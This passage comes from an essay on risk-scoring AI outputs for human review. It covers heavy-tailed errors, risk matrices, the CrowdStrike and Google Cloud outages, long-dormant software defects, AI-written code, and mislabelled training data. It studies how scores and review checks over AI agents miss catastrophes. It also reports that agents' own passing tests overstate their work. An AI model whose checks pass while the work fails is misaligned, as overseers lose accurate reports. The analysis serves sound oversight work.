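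With $k = 10$ and $\alpha = 1.5$, a flagged output is 32 times as likely as an unflagged one to cause a catastrophe, so it makes sense to review flagged outputs first. But there are 99 times as many unflagged outputs, which makes the remaining catastrophes hard for reviewers to catch.

### When the error depends on the score

Independence here means that an output with a predicted loss of $10 is as likely to cost 1,000 times its prediction as one with a predicted loss of $10,000. That could easily be false. People may estimate losses from routine work carelessly, which would make large errors more common at low scores. Or a low score may reflect a hard limit, such as a sandbox with no network access, which would keep the error small.

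Cui and Wang (2024), in *A Breiman's theorem for conditional dependent random vector*, extend the lemma to some kinds of dependence. Let $s(\ell)$ be how common large errors are at predicted loss $\ell$, relative to the average. The constant $E[\hat{L}^{\alpha}]$ becomes $E[s(\hat{L})\,\hat{L}^{\alpha}]$, which multiplies each output's weight by its $s$. In the example with $k = 100$, if large errors are ten times as common among unflagged outputs as among flagged ones, the flagged share of catastrophes falls from 91% to 50% at $\alpha = 1.5$ and from 62% to 14% at $\alpha = 1.1$. If they are instead one-tenth as common among unflagged outputs, the share at $\alpha = 1.5$ rises to 99%.

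This result requires the tail exponent to be the same at every score. If unflagged outputs had an exponent of 1.1 and flagged ones 1.5, the odds that a loss came from an unflagged output would rise by a factor of 2.5 for every tenfold increase in the size of the loss. Nearly all sufficiently large losses would then come from unflagged outputs, however well the score predicted ordinary losses.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues studied IT projects, a rare case where somebody has measured both the prediction and the outcome. They considered whether managers estimate small projects less carefully, which could produce more extreme overruns. They split the projects into three groups by estimated cost and found similar power-law tails in each, with no significant difference (p = 0.863). Differences between project types weren't significant either. This fits the independence assumption, although failing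 to find a difference doesn't prove there is none, and the data leave out projects that organisations abandoned. If risk scores had the same error exponent of 1.3, flagged outputs would account for between 17% and 80% of catastrophes in the example. But project budgets are careful cost estimates, and nobody has shown that errors in quick risk scores follow a distribution of the same shape.

### Where large errors come from

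An output's severity depends largely on its context. A command to delete a table is harmless in a test database but disastrous in a hospital's patient records. A scorer that reads only the command will predict the same loss for both, so the difference in actual loss becomes part of the error factor. The context can also change after scoring, for example when another team starts relying on a script that was meant for one person.

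Shared components make many errors large at once. Suppose that 10,000 outputs each have a predicted loss of $10 and all rely on one library. If the library fails and each loss is 1,000 times its prediction, every output costs $10,000 and the total is $100 million. Scoring each output separately would flag none of them. Engelke and colleagues model such situations as a common factor that multiplies several individual ones. If the common factor has a power-law tail and the individual factors have lighter tails, extreme losses tend to coincide. If the common factor has the lighter tail, extreme losses coincide only as much as extreme values of the individual factors do, at least when those factors have the same distribution.

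Many scales also have a top value. If the top value represents a predicted loss of $c$, then $F$ is at least $L/c$, so the error factor's tail is at least as heavy as that of the losses. A capped score therefore can't have a heavier tail than the error factor. The organisation still flags outputs at the top of the scale, so a cap alone doesn't hide catastrophes among low scores, but reviewers can't tell a $1 million risk from a $1 billion one when both get the top score.

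Scoring by category loses information at every level of the scale. The standard tool is the *risk matrix*, a table with grades of likelihood on one side, grades of severity on the other, and a priority such as low, medium or high in each cell. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, which may be less than 10%. A matrix can also give very different risks the same rating, or rate the smaller of two risks higher. Cox found that when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, the ratings can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

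A matrix with two grades each for likelihood and severity is enough to show why outputs with low scores can still cause the largest losses. Suppose "likely" means a chance above 10%, "severe" means a loss above $100,000, and an output must meet at least one of these thresholds to be rated medium.

| Output | Chance of failure | Loss if it fails | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and cheap | 12% | $10,000 | Medium | $1,200 |
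| In between | 8% | $80,000 | Low | $6,400 |
| Rare and costly | 1% | $300,000 | Medium | $3,000 |

The output with the largest expected loss gets the lowest rating because it falls just below the cutoffs for both likelihood and severity. In practice, likelihood and severity are often negatively correlated, since people usually fix problems that are both frequent and severe.

Six years after Cox criticized risk matrices, *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* found little practical response in the public health literature. *Critical risk identification in construction projects using 2D and 3D risk matrices* still describes matrices as among the most widely used tools for assessing risk. The low, medium and high ratings that OpenAI recommends for agents' tools compress the range of losses as matrices do, though they aren't a full risk matrix.

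### The CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon security software watches for attacks on customers' computers. On Windows, its sensor runs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. The July 2024 failure came from human work, not an AI system, and CrowdStrike hasn't published a risk score for the update. But the company classified updates to decide how much checking each one needed, which is a simple form of risk scoring.

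CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two classes of update. CrowdStrike tested new sensor code automatically and manually, then released it to its own computers, then to early adopters, and then to everyone else. Customers could stay one or two versions behind. "Rapid Response Content", which defines the patterns of behaviour the sensor looks for, counted as configuration data. An automated validator checked it, but CrowdStrike didn't stage its rollout, and customers couldn't hold it back in the same way.

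On 28 February 2024, CrowdStrike released a sensor version with a new template for detecting attacks that abuse communication between programs. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the template's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor code supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed the mismatch, because all twelve automated test cases had a wildcard in the 21st field, which matches any value, so the sensor never had to look up the missing one. The template passed a stress test on 5 March, and CrowdStrike released the first update based on it the same day. Three more updates followed in April, also with wildcards in the 21st field, and all three worked as expected.

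At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more updates of the same kind, one of which required a specific match in the 21st input. The validator approved that update because it checked it against the definition, which listed 21 inputs. On customers' machines, the sensor had a list of only 20 inputs, so when it tried to read the 21st, it read past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* (2024) reports that each machine that had already crashed needed manual repair and that the outage disrupted hospitals and airlines. About 99% of the Windows sensors were back online by 29 July.

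In *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), Microsoft estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows devices. It attributes the broad economic and social effects to CrowdStrike's use by enterprises that run many critical services. The number of machines would not have indicated the scale of these effects, and neither would the size of the change, since the decisive difference from earlier updates was one matching rule in one field.

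CrowdStrike lists the earlier successful updates among its reasons for trusting the new one. Those updates all had a wildcard in the 21st field, so their success gave no information about an update without one.

To address the specific fault, CrowdStrike has had its compiler check the number of inputs since 27 July, made the sensor check that a value exists before reading it, and added tests that use a specific match in every field. To guard against other faults, it now tests every new update of this kind, releases it in stages, waits between stages to look for problems, and lets customers choose when and where to install it. A staged release works without a correct risk score because it limits how many machines a bad update can reach before someone notices. It helps only with faults that appear quickly, as this one did.

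The published severity score for Heartbleed shows a similar error. This 2014 flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, let an attacker read pieces of a server's memory, which could include passwords and private encryption keys. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 5.0 out of 10, a medium severity, under the scoring system of the time. The score included a partial loss of confidentiality on the affected server and no direct damage to its data or availability. It left out what someone could do with a stolen key. Version 3 of the system rates the flaw 7.5, a high severity. The original score probably did little harm, because the flaw's discoverers publicised it so widely that administrators had little need of a score to decide to patch it.

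### Can better information move catastrophes into the high scores?

The error factor covers whatever the score leaves out, so its tail depends on the score. If the causes of extreme losses are visible in advance, a better score could include them and leave less to the error factor. The physicist Didier Sornette has long argued that many extremes have such causes.

In *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, Sornette (2009) argues that some of the largest events are outliers with their own mechanisms, which he calls "dragon-kings". His examples come from six areas, including financial crashes, epileptic seizures and the failure of materials under stress. Such events often happen near a tipping point, where a small change in conditions moves the whole system into a different state. Sornette opposes the view, described in *Prediction* (2010), that a great earthquake is a small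 earthquake that did not stop growing, so nothing distinguishes it at the start.

In *Mastering Uncertainty*, Sornette (2025) explains that as a system approaches a tipping point, it recovers more slowly from shocks, its parts move together more, and its fluctuations grow. These warning signs don't show exactly when the change will happen. Sornette reports that his group warned in advance of the 2006 peak in US house prices and of major falls in the Chinese stock market. He and Dmitry Chernov also studied more than 500 industrial and other disasters and found that organisations had often suppressed signs of danger. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, for example, engineers had data showing that damage to its seals increased sharply in the cold.

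This is a serious objection to treating every extreme loss as bad luck. But the essay lists successful warnings without saying how many false alarms there were, so it doesn't show how much reviewing such signals would save. The warning signs also come from watching one system over time, whereas a risk score is usually based on a single output when it appears. CrowdStrike's template gave no sign of growing strain between March and July. But its failure had a distinct cause that someone could have found with a simple count of inputs, if they had thought to do one, which supports Sornette's broader point that a catastrophe can be detectable in advance.

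The most obvious addition to a score is data on dependencies. An organisation could record how many systems rely on the thing an output changes, whether a fault there could crash them, and how many would receive the change at once. If adding this data made flagged outputs 100 times as dangerous as the rest, instead of 10 times, the flagged share of catastrophes in the earlier example would rise from 24% to 91% at $\alpha = 1.5$, without any change in the error's tail. In theory, larger gains may be possible. Bobbia and Stoev find that in certain models precision at the extremes can become perfect if the features draw on all the hidden factors that drive the loss. Their method also does well at predicting the strongest class of solar flares.

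Dependency data would have raised the score of every CrowdStrike Rapid Response update, because they all went to the same sensor on the same critical machines. It wouldn't have distinguished the July update from the four harmless ones before it, but it could still have justified releasing all such updates in stages.

The map of dependencies will also be incomplete. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that even in a well-planned IT system, nobody can anticipate some of the links between components, because they develop as the system does. Clinton's incident-response agent acquired such a link when a newer model began prompting another agent to write code, so a map made the day before would not have included it.

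## Defects that stay dormant until something triggers them

The trigger for a latent defect may not exist until after approval, as with the new link between Clinton's agents. It might be an unusual input, a new setting or code that another team hasn't written yet. In that case, a scorer can examine the defect on the day of approval but not its trigger.

### How a defect gets past the tests

A person or an AI agent writes a fault into a piece of work. The tests pass because none of them creates the conditions that trigger the fault. The work then spreads as people install it on more machines, copy it or build other systems on it. When those conditions later occur, every copy exposed to them fails.

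If a defect's trigger occurs in a fraction $q$ of uses, the chance that $n$ independent tests all miss it is $(1-q)^n$. If $q$ is one in a million, 1,000 tests will miss the defect 99.9% of the time. But if 10,000 machines each run the code 1,000 times a day, it will fail about ten times a day, and someone will soon notice. The defects that stay dormant for years are mostly those whose $q$ is zero, or close to it, until something changes. More tests of the same kind don't find these, because when $q$ is zero, $(1-q)^n$ is 1 however large $n$ is.

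Sohn, Soremekun and Papadakis (2025), in *Latent Mutants*, planted 131,308 small artificial faults in 13 open-source Java projects. About 11.2% passed the existing tests, and 3.5% were latent, passing at first but failing in a later version of the project. The latent faults took 104 days on average to show up. A simple model that used the type of fault and the history of the code identified latent faults with a balanced accuracy of 67%, compared with 50% for guessing.

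The five consequence proxies in the first section describe the work as it stands at approval, so none of them measures $q$. Even a correct reversibility rating can go out of date as other code starts to rely on the new version.

### Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025

Google's incident report, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces in full, describes a latent defect with unusually clear dates. Requests to Google Cloud pass through a system called Service Control, which checks that the customer is authorised and within quota. Each region runs its own copy, which reads its policies from a regional database. Google replicates policy changes worldwide almost instantly because quotas apply globally.

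On 29 May, Google added an extra type of quota check to Service Control and released it region by region. The new code couldn't handle missing values, but it ran only in response to a certain kind of policy change. Nobody made such a change during the rollout, so the faulty code reached every region without running.

At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change of that kind, with unintended blank fields, went into the regional databases and reached every region within seconds. Service Control read the blank fields, tried to use a value that wasn't there, and crashed repeatedly around the world.

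Google's engineers began work within two minutes and found the cause within ten. The developers had included a "red button" to turn off the new check, and the engineers finished applying it within 40 minutes. One large region took up to 2 hours 40 minutes to recover, because the restarting copies of Service Control overloaded the database they all depended on. Service Control lacked the random delays that spread such restarts out, a second latent defect that hadn't mattered until the copies restarted together. The outage also took down the system Google uses to announce outages, so the first public notice came about an hour after the crashes began.

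Anyone scoring either change alone would have had little evidence of the risk. The code had run in every region without trouble, and the policy was an edit to data. The loss came from combining them, as it did when CrowdStrike's code from February read its data from July.

### What staged release, waiting periods and feature flags catch

Staged release suits faults that show up quickly, as CrowdStrike's did. Google's faulty code passed every stage because none contained the trigger, which came later in a policy that was released everywhere at once.

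Waiting longer between stages has the same weakness. By 12 June the new code had been out for two weeks without a failure, but the faulty path had never run. How many times the new code has run, and in how many different conditions, matters more than how many days have passed. By counting executions, Google would have seen that it had no evidence about the new path.

Even when triggers arrive steadily, few slow defects surface during a short wait. If lags are exponentially distributed with mean $m$, a share $1 - e^{-w/m}$ of the defects surfaces within a wait of length $w$. With a mean lag of 2.1 years, 1.8% would surface within two weeks and 38% within a year.

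A feature flag lets operators install code without turning it on, then enable it gradually, usually for internal users first. Google says a flag would have let it catch the problem in staging. That is plausible, but only if a policy with blank fields was present before the rollout finished, because the crash needed both that policy and the new check. If Google had enabled the check gradually while such a policy was present, only the first few projects would have failed. If it had finished enabling the check everywhere before 12 June, the blank fields would have caused the same worldwide crash, and the flag would have been useful only as an off switch, which Google already had.

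Google also promised to spread globally replicated data in increments. Whatever state the flag was in, this would have limited the crash to the first region that received the blank fields. But an organisation can only stage triggers that it releases itself, not an attacker's message or a customer's strange file. It can still reduce the damage from those. Google, for example, plans to let requests through when one of Service Control's checks breaks, though the check might have refused some of them.

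### How long bugs hide in the Linux kernel

Many bugs stay hidden for much longer than two weeks. *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20* (Qu, 2026) draws a much larger sample from the history of the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers. Kernel developers who fix a bug are expected to add a "Fixes" tag naming the commit (a recorded set of changes) that introduced it. Qu collected 125,183 pairs of bug-introducing and bug-fixing commits and measured the time between them. The mean was 2.1 years and the median only 0.7, because a minority of bugs lasted very long.

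| Time from introduction to fix | Qu's data | Exponential with the same mean |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year | 57% | 38% |
| Over 5 years | 13.5% | 9% |
| Over 10 years | 4.2% | 0.9% |

Lags of over ten years are about five times as common as an exponential distribution would predict. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in 20 smaller open-source projects. Maintainers fixed 2,457 of the bugs present on 1 January 2025 in the next 18 months. A heavy-tailed lognormal curve fitted the timing of the fixes better than an exponential one, and the fitted models imply that maintainers would fix between 7,200 and 9,400 of those bugs within ten years. The fixes made in the first 18 months would be at most about a third of that total.

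In the kernel, race conditions took longest to find, with a mean of 5.1 years. These bugs appear only when two operations overlap in a particular way, perhaps once in a million runs. Bugs in drivers for CAN bus, a network used in vehicles, lasted 4.2 years on average, compared with 1.1 years for bugs in a component called BPF. Qu thinks this is probably because BPF gets much more fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes.

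One bug lasted from August 2006 to August 2025. A developer had fixed a deadlock by removing a line that released an object from memory, which created a case where the system never released the object. A later developer had to run one particular test in a loop for about 20 minutes to reproduce the leak.

The data have serious limitations, the most important being that they leave out bugs nobody has found. Only about 28% of the commits that mention a fix carry a proper tag. Qu measured the time to a fix, which includes any delay after someone noticed the bug. The records begin in April 2005, so they can't show a lag much longer than the maximum of 20.7 years, and the bug with that lag may be older than the records.

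Qu's figures for progress over time are less reliable. Qu reports that 0% of bugs introduced in 2010 were found within a year, against 69% of those from 2022, and calls this real progress. But *Bugs and fixes in the kernel history* (Corbet, 2022) traces the first tag in the current form to October 2013. Any fix made within a year of a 2010 bug dates from 2011 at the latest, nearly two years before that tag appeared. Qu's program searched for tags in the current form, so it couldn't count those fixes, and the 0% is almost certainly an artefact. The 9.9-year average for 2010 is too high for the same reason. The 69% for 2022 is also too high, because the total leaves out bugs from that year that are still hidden. Kernel developers may well be finding bugs faster, but this comparison doesn't show it.

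Leaving out quick fixes from before 2013 makes the overall mean too long, while leaving out undiscovered bugs makes it too short.

Qu's best evidence that a score can detect latent defects is VulnBERT, a model that rates the risk of each kernel commit. It gave the 2006 commit a 72% risk, partly because the change removed a release and kept the matching acquisition. On commits from 2024, it flagged 92.2% of those that introduced bugs and 1.2% of the safe ones. The reported precision of 98.7% implies that about half of the test commits were buggy. Qu (2026), in *Who Writes the Bugs?*, puts the real proportion at about 9%. At that rate, roughly 88% of the model's alarms would be correct, which is still impressive. However, the test could only count a 2024 commit as buggy if someone had fixed the bug by January 2026, so the results provide little evidence about bugs that take longer to find.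 The 2006 commit may also have been in the training data. Finally, VulnBERT scores whether a fault is present, not how much harm it will do or what will trigger it.

### Old flaws in code that tests had already run

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without exposing the flaw, because only a very particular video would trigger it. If the flaw had instead struck at random once in a million runs, those tests would have had a 99.3% chance of exposing it.

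*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a defect in FFmpeg that ordinary videos don't trigger. FFmpeg divides each video frame into slices and records which slice owns each block of the picture, using the number 65,535 to mean "no slice". Real videos have only a handful of slices per frame, so no slice gets that number. But an attacker can build a frame with 65,536 slices, the last of which is numbered 65,535. FFmpeg then mistakes a block that doesn't exist for part of that slice and writes outside its memory.

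The underlying mistake dates from 2003, but it became a vulnerability only in 2010, when someone reorganised the code. A low risk score for the 2003 change would have been reasonable at the time. An accurate score for the 2010 change would have had to account for a choice another developer had made seven years earlier. Carlini and colleagues don't rate the flaw as critical, because it would be hard to turn into a working attack.

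The model also found a 27-year-old flaw that could do more damage, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When packets go missing on a network connection, the receiver reports which ranges of data did arrive. OpenBSD crashes if a reported range starts both before a gap in the data and after the last byte received. A start about two billion away from the real position meets these seemingly contradictory conditions, because the numbers that mark positions wrap round like hours on a clock. OpenBSD didn't check that the start was plausible, so anyone who could connect to the machine could crash it. Ordinary connections never send such a number, so the flaw didn't show up in decades of normal use.

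### How dormant defects accumulate

If defects enter at a steady rate, the average number dormant at any time is the rate multiplied by the mean lag:

$$1{,}000 \text{ a year} \times 2.1 \text{ years} = 2{,}100$$

By Little's law, a standard result about queues, the number of dormant defects levels off at the rate at which they are introduced multiplied by the average lag before they are triggered. Reaching that level takes time. If lags are exponentially distributed and average about two years, about 800 of the first year's 1,000 defects will still be dormant at the end of the year, so an organisation that has just started to accept AI outputs at volume will see few of the failures that the defects it has already accepted will cause.

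Slow defects make up a much larger share of dormant defects than of newly introduced ones. In Qu's data, 9.3% of bugs lasted between five and ten years and 4.2% lasted longer. Even if every bug in those groups had only the minimum lag, they would add $0.093 \times 5 + 0.042 \times 10 = 0.885$ years to the mean. With 1,000 new defects a year, these groups would account for 13.5% of the defects introduced but at least 885 of the 2,100 dormant ones, or 42%. Finding the quick defects sooner would leave most of these slow ones in place.

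The actual number of dormant defects is higher than this count if some are never discovered, since those stay in the code until someone deletes it. The count also doesn't predict losses, because most dormant defects would do little harm if triggered, while a few, like Google's, would do a great deal.

### Defects in AI-written code

Researchers have begun to follow AI-written code after projects accept it, usually through pull requests (proposed changes that a maintainer can merge). *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) looked for later fixes to merged pull requests. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) and *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed individual lines of code. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) tracked problems that automatic code checkers could detect.

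| Study | Follow-up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | 30 days | Odds of a confirmed fix 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for humans' |
| Xia and Miller | Up to 13 months | Bug fixes changed 4.0% of agents' lines within 180 days, against 2.7% of humans' |
| Rahman and colleagues | At least 5 months | Agents' lines changed at a 17% lower rate, counting changes for any reason |
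| Liu and colleagues | Over 9 months for the oldest code | 22.7% of 464,900 problems in AI-written code still present |

The results conflict less than they seem to. Rahman and colleagues counted every modification, including new features, and their result depends on giving each pull request equal weight. Xia and Miller also found no clear difference in the overall rate of change, but they found that corrections were 49% more frequent for agents' lines, with a 95% interval from 5% to 112%.

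Two other studies favour the agents. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds a lower share of bug-introducing commits in agents' pull requests than in humans'. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) finds that AI commits come just before human bug fixes less often than their share of commits would predict. But the second study checks only the last commit to the same file before each fix, so it would usually miss a defect that lay dormant through several later changes.

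Liu and colleagues come closest to measuring how long defects survive. They found that 21.3% of problems less than three months old had survived, compared with 22.8% of those over nine months old. If developers removed problems at a steady rate, far fewer of the old ones would remain. Developers may remove most problems early and rarely return to the rest, although the older code also comes from different projects and tools. In one case, the coding agent Devin passed an undefined variable to a function, which caused an error whenever that code ran, and the maintainer took 42 days to fix it. But 89.3% of the problems were matters of style and maintainability, and a checker could detect all of them, so they aren't typical of defects that stay dormant until something unusual triggers them.

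None of these studies can show whether AI-written code contains defects that will last for years, because most of the code is too new. In Qu's kernel data, 43% of the bugs took more than a year to fix. A study that ran for 30 days, or even 13 months, would have missed most or all of those long-lived bugs.

*Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 212 real changes that each introduced a defect, which a later change repaired after a median of 88 days and a maximum of 1,215. In one, a developer changed how the testing tool Pytest recognises isolated Python installations. The change relied on a marker file that one popular type of installation doesn't create, and users reported the damage within 23 days. The researchers gave the original tasks to eleven AI models without mentioning the defects. The models completed 60.7% of the tasks on average, but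 completed the task and avoided the defect in only 14.8%. When told about the defect, they succeeded 91.2% of the time, so they could usually make the repair but hadn't foreseen the need for it. Popular sets of code-review instructions didn't help, which suggests that scoring systems that ask a second model to spot such faults may miss them too.

Agents' own tests add little assurance. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents built software in stages. Hidden tests passed in 50.4% of all stages, and in 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes a large program that passed every test its agents had written but could at first build little beyond a simple C program. Realistic use exposed the missing features, which took about another week to finish.

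### Does AI bug-finding shorten the lag?

The FFmpeg and OpenBSD flaws are also the best argument that the kernel's history is a poor guide to the future, because Mythos Preview found both with almost no human help. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Anthropic reports finding thousands of serious vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser. If organisations search old code this way, they will find many defects now that would otherwise have stayed hidden for another decade.

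However, a defect remains dangerous until someone fixes it, and fixing defects has been slower than finding them. In April 2026, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found. Much of that delay was deliberate, since Anthropic had people check the most severe reports before sending them out. But Paina and colleagues expect a long backlog for ordinary bugs too. They judged about 85% of the agents' findings in their test to be real bugs, and estimate that maintainers working at their current pace would leave over two thirds of those unfixed for at least ten years. The 91.2% success rate in Patel and colleagues' experiment suggests that AI models could write many of the repairs, but someone would still have to check each repair for new defects, since a repair introduced the 19-year-old kernel bug.

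AI searches also miss many of the bugs that matter to maintainers. The best of the ten models that Paina and colleagues tested found 20.8% of the bugs that maintainers later fixed. Spending more raised that share, and the test didn't include Mythos Preview, so stronger systems may do better. The agents were weakest on bugs that depend on circumstances outside the code. Only 4.7% of their findings needed a specific environment to appear, compared with 10.8% of the bugs that maintainers fixed. Google's defect needed a particular policy in a live database, although a careful reader could have noticed that the code didn't handle blank values.

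Cheap searches for security flaws can also help attackers trigger them sooner. The OpenBSD flaw was harmless for 27 years partly because nobody who wanted to crash those machines knew about it. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more in the long run but warn that attackers could have the advantage at first.

The effect of AI bug-finding on the stock of dormant defects depends on how much new code is added. If AI bug-finding halves the mean lag from 2.1 years to 1.05, but AI coding doubles the number of new defects to 2,000 a year, the stock is still 2,100. An organisation that wants a smaller stock has to reduce the lag by a larger factor than its rate of new defects grows, and it gains most from searching old code, where the longest-dormant defects are.

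## Training a score on outcomes that have not yet arrived

Every dormant defect also adds a wrong label to the data an organisation uses to train its risk score. To train the score, the organisation lists the consequence proxies for each past output, labels the output harmful or safe, and fits a formula that predicts the labels from the proxies. It labels an output harmful when somebody has seen harm and traced it to that output, so a "safe" label usually means only that nobody has done so yet.

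### What a 60-day window reveals

Statisticians call data *right-censored* when observation ends before some of the outcomes have happened. Suppose that an organisation labels each output 60 days after it takes effect, the same length of record that Meta used to check its automated code review. Of 10,000 outputs, 1,000 contain a defect. If detection lags are exponential with a median of 0.7 years, as in Qu's kernel data, the share of defects that surface within $w$ years is

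$$G(w) = 1 - 2^{-w/0.7}$$

Sixty days is 0.164 years, so $G$ is 15%. The records will list 150 outputs as harmful and 9,850 as safe, but 850 of those listed as safe are defective. The apparent rate of harm is 1.5%, while the true rate is 10%.

This doesn't have to spoil the ranking. If every kind of output has the same distribution of lags, each kind's apparent rate is 15% of its true rate, and the order stays the same. The organisation can divide every rate by 0.15 and carry on. The ranking goes wrong when some kinds of defect surface more slowly than others. Here are two kinds of output that are equally likely to be defective:

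| Kind of output | True defect rate | Median lag | Apparent rate after 60 days | Apparent rate after 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick to fail | 10% | 60 days | 5.0% | 9.9% |
| Slow to fail | 10% | 5 years | 0.23% | 1.3% |

A score trained on the 60-day labels would rate the slow kind as 22 times safer than the quick kind. With labels collected after a year, it would still rate the slow kind as nearly 8 times safer. The score would treat any features that distinguish the slow kind, such as code that handles rare timing conditions, as signs of safety.

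Using every recorded output helps less if the organisation is growing, because more of its outputs are recent. If its volume of outputs doubles every $d$ years and the lags before defects surface are exponentially distributed with median $m$, the share of all its defects that have surfaced so far is $d/(d+m)$. With volume doubling every six months, that share is 42% for a median lag of 0.7 years and 9% for a median lag of five years.

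A heavier-tailed lag makes the correction harder. Under an exponential distribution, hidden defects surface at a constant rate, so a defect that has been hidden for five years is as likely to surface next month as a new one. An organisation that has measured this rate over a short period can work out how many defects remain. If the lags have a heavy tail, the rate falls as defects age, and the number remaining depends on lags longer than any in the records. The exponential curve with a median of 0.7 years fits Qu's data fairly well for the first year, but Qu found about 19 times as many defects still hidden after five years as the curve predicts. An organisation with one year of records would have little chance of telling which of these patterns its defects follow, since it doesn't know the total number of defects.

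### Discovery delays in open-source projects

Researchers who predict software defects have measured the delay before an outcome is known for years, and they call it *verification latency*. *Class Imbalance Evolution and Verification Latency in Just-in-Time Software Defect Prediction*, by Cabral, Minku and colleagues, studied ten GitHub projects using a tool that traces each bug fix back to the change that introduced the bug. The delay between a bug's introduction and its discovery ranged from one day to 4,210 days (about 11.5 years), and project medians ranged from 15 to 416.5 days.

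Their figures also show that the lags have longer tails than an exponential distribution. Under an exponential distribution, the time by which three quarters of defects have surfaced is exactly twice the median. In the ten projects, it was about 2.5 to 9.3 times the median.

Cabral and colleagues suggest labelling a code change clean if 90 days pass without a defect, and correcting the label if a defect turns up later. In two of their ten projects, well over half of the faulty changes would still count as clean after 90 days. A longer wait would give more accurate labels but older data, and the signs of a risky change shift as developers join or leave and the code changes. Cabral and colleagues cite earlier work in which defect predictors lost significant accuracy after one year.

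They also tested the effect of withholding known labels. One method waited the full 90 days before using any label, even when the defect had appeared earlier, and assumed that the proportion of changes that were faulty stayed constant. On the project Fabric8, its recall (the share of faulty changes it identified) was 99.8% lower than that of a method that used each defect as soon as it appeared and kept updating the proportion. The methods differ in both respects, so the gap isn't due to the wait alone.

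In a more general setting, Csaba, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* that accuracy fell markedly when labels arrived late. Several sophisticated methods that used the newest unlabelled data did no better than simply training on the late labels. The researchers recovered the lost accuracy by training mostly on older labelled examples that resembled the newest unlabelled ones. In their setting, however, an example has no label until its label arrives, whereas an organisation that records an output as safe because no one has reported harm gives it a label immediately, and that label may be wrong.

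*On the Validity of Retrospective Predictive Performance Evaluation Procedures* (Song, Minku and Yao, 2023) provides the best evidence that these delays matter less than they seem to. It measures how far wrong labels distort tests of a defect predictor on past changes in 13 GitHub projects. Extending the minimum wait from 15 to 90 days cut the share of faulty changes labelled clean by a median of about 15 percentage points, and by 46 in one project. Yet the estimated performance was always within 3 percentage points of the true figure, and typically within 1. Most changes in a test on past data are much older than the minimum wait, so their defects have had time to appear.

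That is reassuring for researchers who compare methods on long histories, but an organisation that monitors a live score needs to know how well it works on this month's outputs. In an earlier study of that situation, Song and Minku found that the choice of waiting time significantly affected whether the results were valid. Shorter waits usually gave better estimates, because old data distorted the estimates more than wrong labels did. Both studies also rely on the defects people had found by the time the data were collected, so code with a defect that nobody had found by then counts as clean throughout. They also count a defect that costs $100 as much as one that costs $1 million.

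### When review removes the outcome

Unlike censored harm, which arrives later, harm that a reviewer prevents never arrives, so its absence from the records can mislead a score however long the organisation waits. Suppose that an agent proposes 100 database deletions a month, 20 of which would destroy something important. The score flags all 100, and reviewers stop 19 of the 20 destructive ones. The records then show one loss in 100 deletions. If other outputs cause a loss 2% of the time, a score retrained on these records will rate deletions as safer than average. Deletions will then fall below the review threshold, and the 20 destructive ones each month will go ahead unreviewed.

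In the *selective labels* problem, an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses bail as its main example. A judge can find out whether a defendant would return to court only by releasing them. This makes it difficult to compare an algorithm with judges, because the released defendants aren't a random sample and the judges may have chosen them for reasons missing from the data.

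Their remedy, called *contraction*, uses differences in leniency between decision-makers. Suppose that an organisation assigns flagged outputs to reviewers at random. One reviewer lets 90 out of 100 through, and a stricter one lets through 70. The organisation takes the lenient reviewer's 90, whose outcomes it can observe, and removes the 20 with the highest risk scores. It then compares the failure rate of the remaining 70 with that of the strict reviewer's 70. If the remaining 70 fail less often, screening with the score worked better than the strict reviewer's judgement. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues tested the approach on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) makes the same idea more rigorous by treating the random assignment as an *instrumental variable*, something that affects whether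 an output gets through but has no effect of its own on how harmful the output is.

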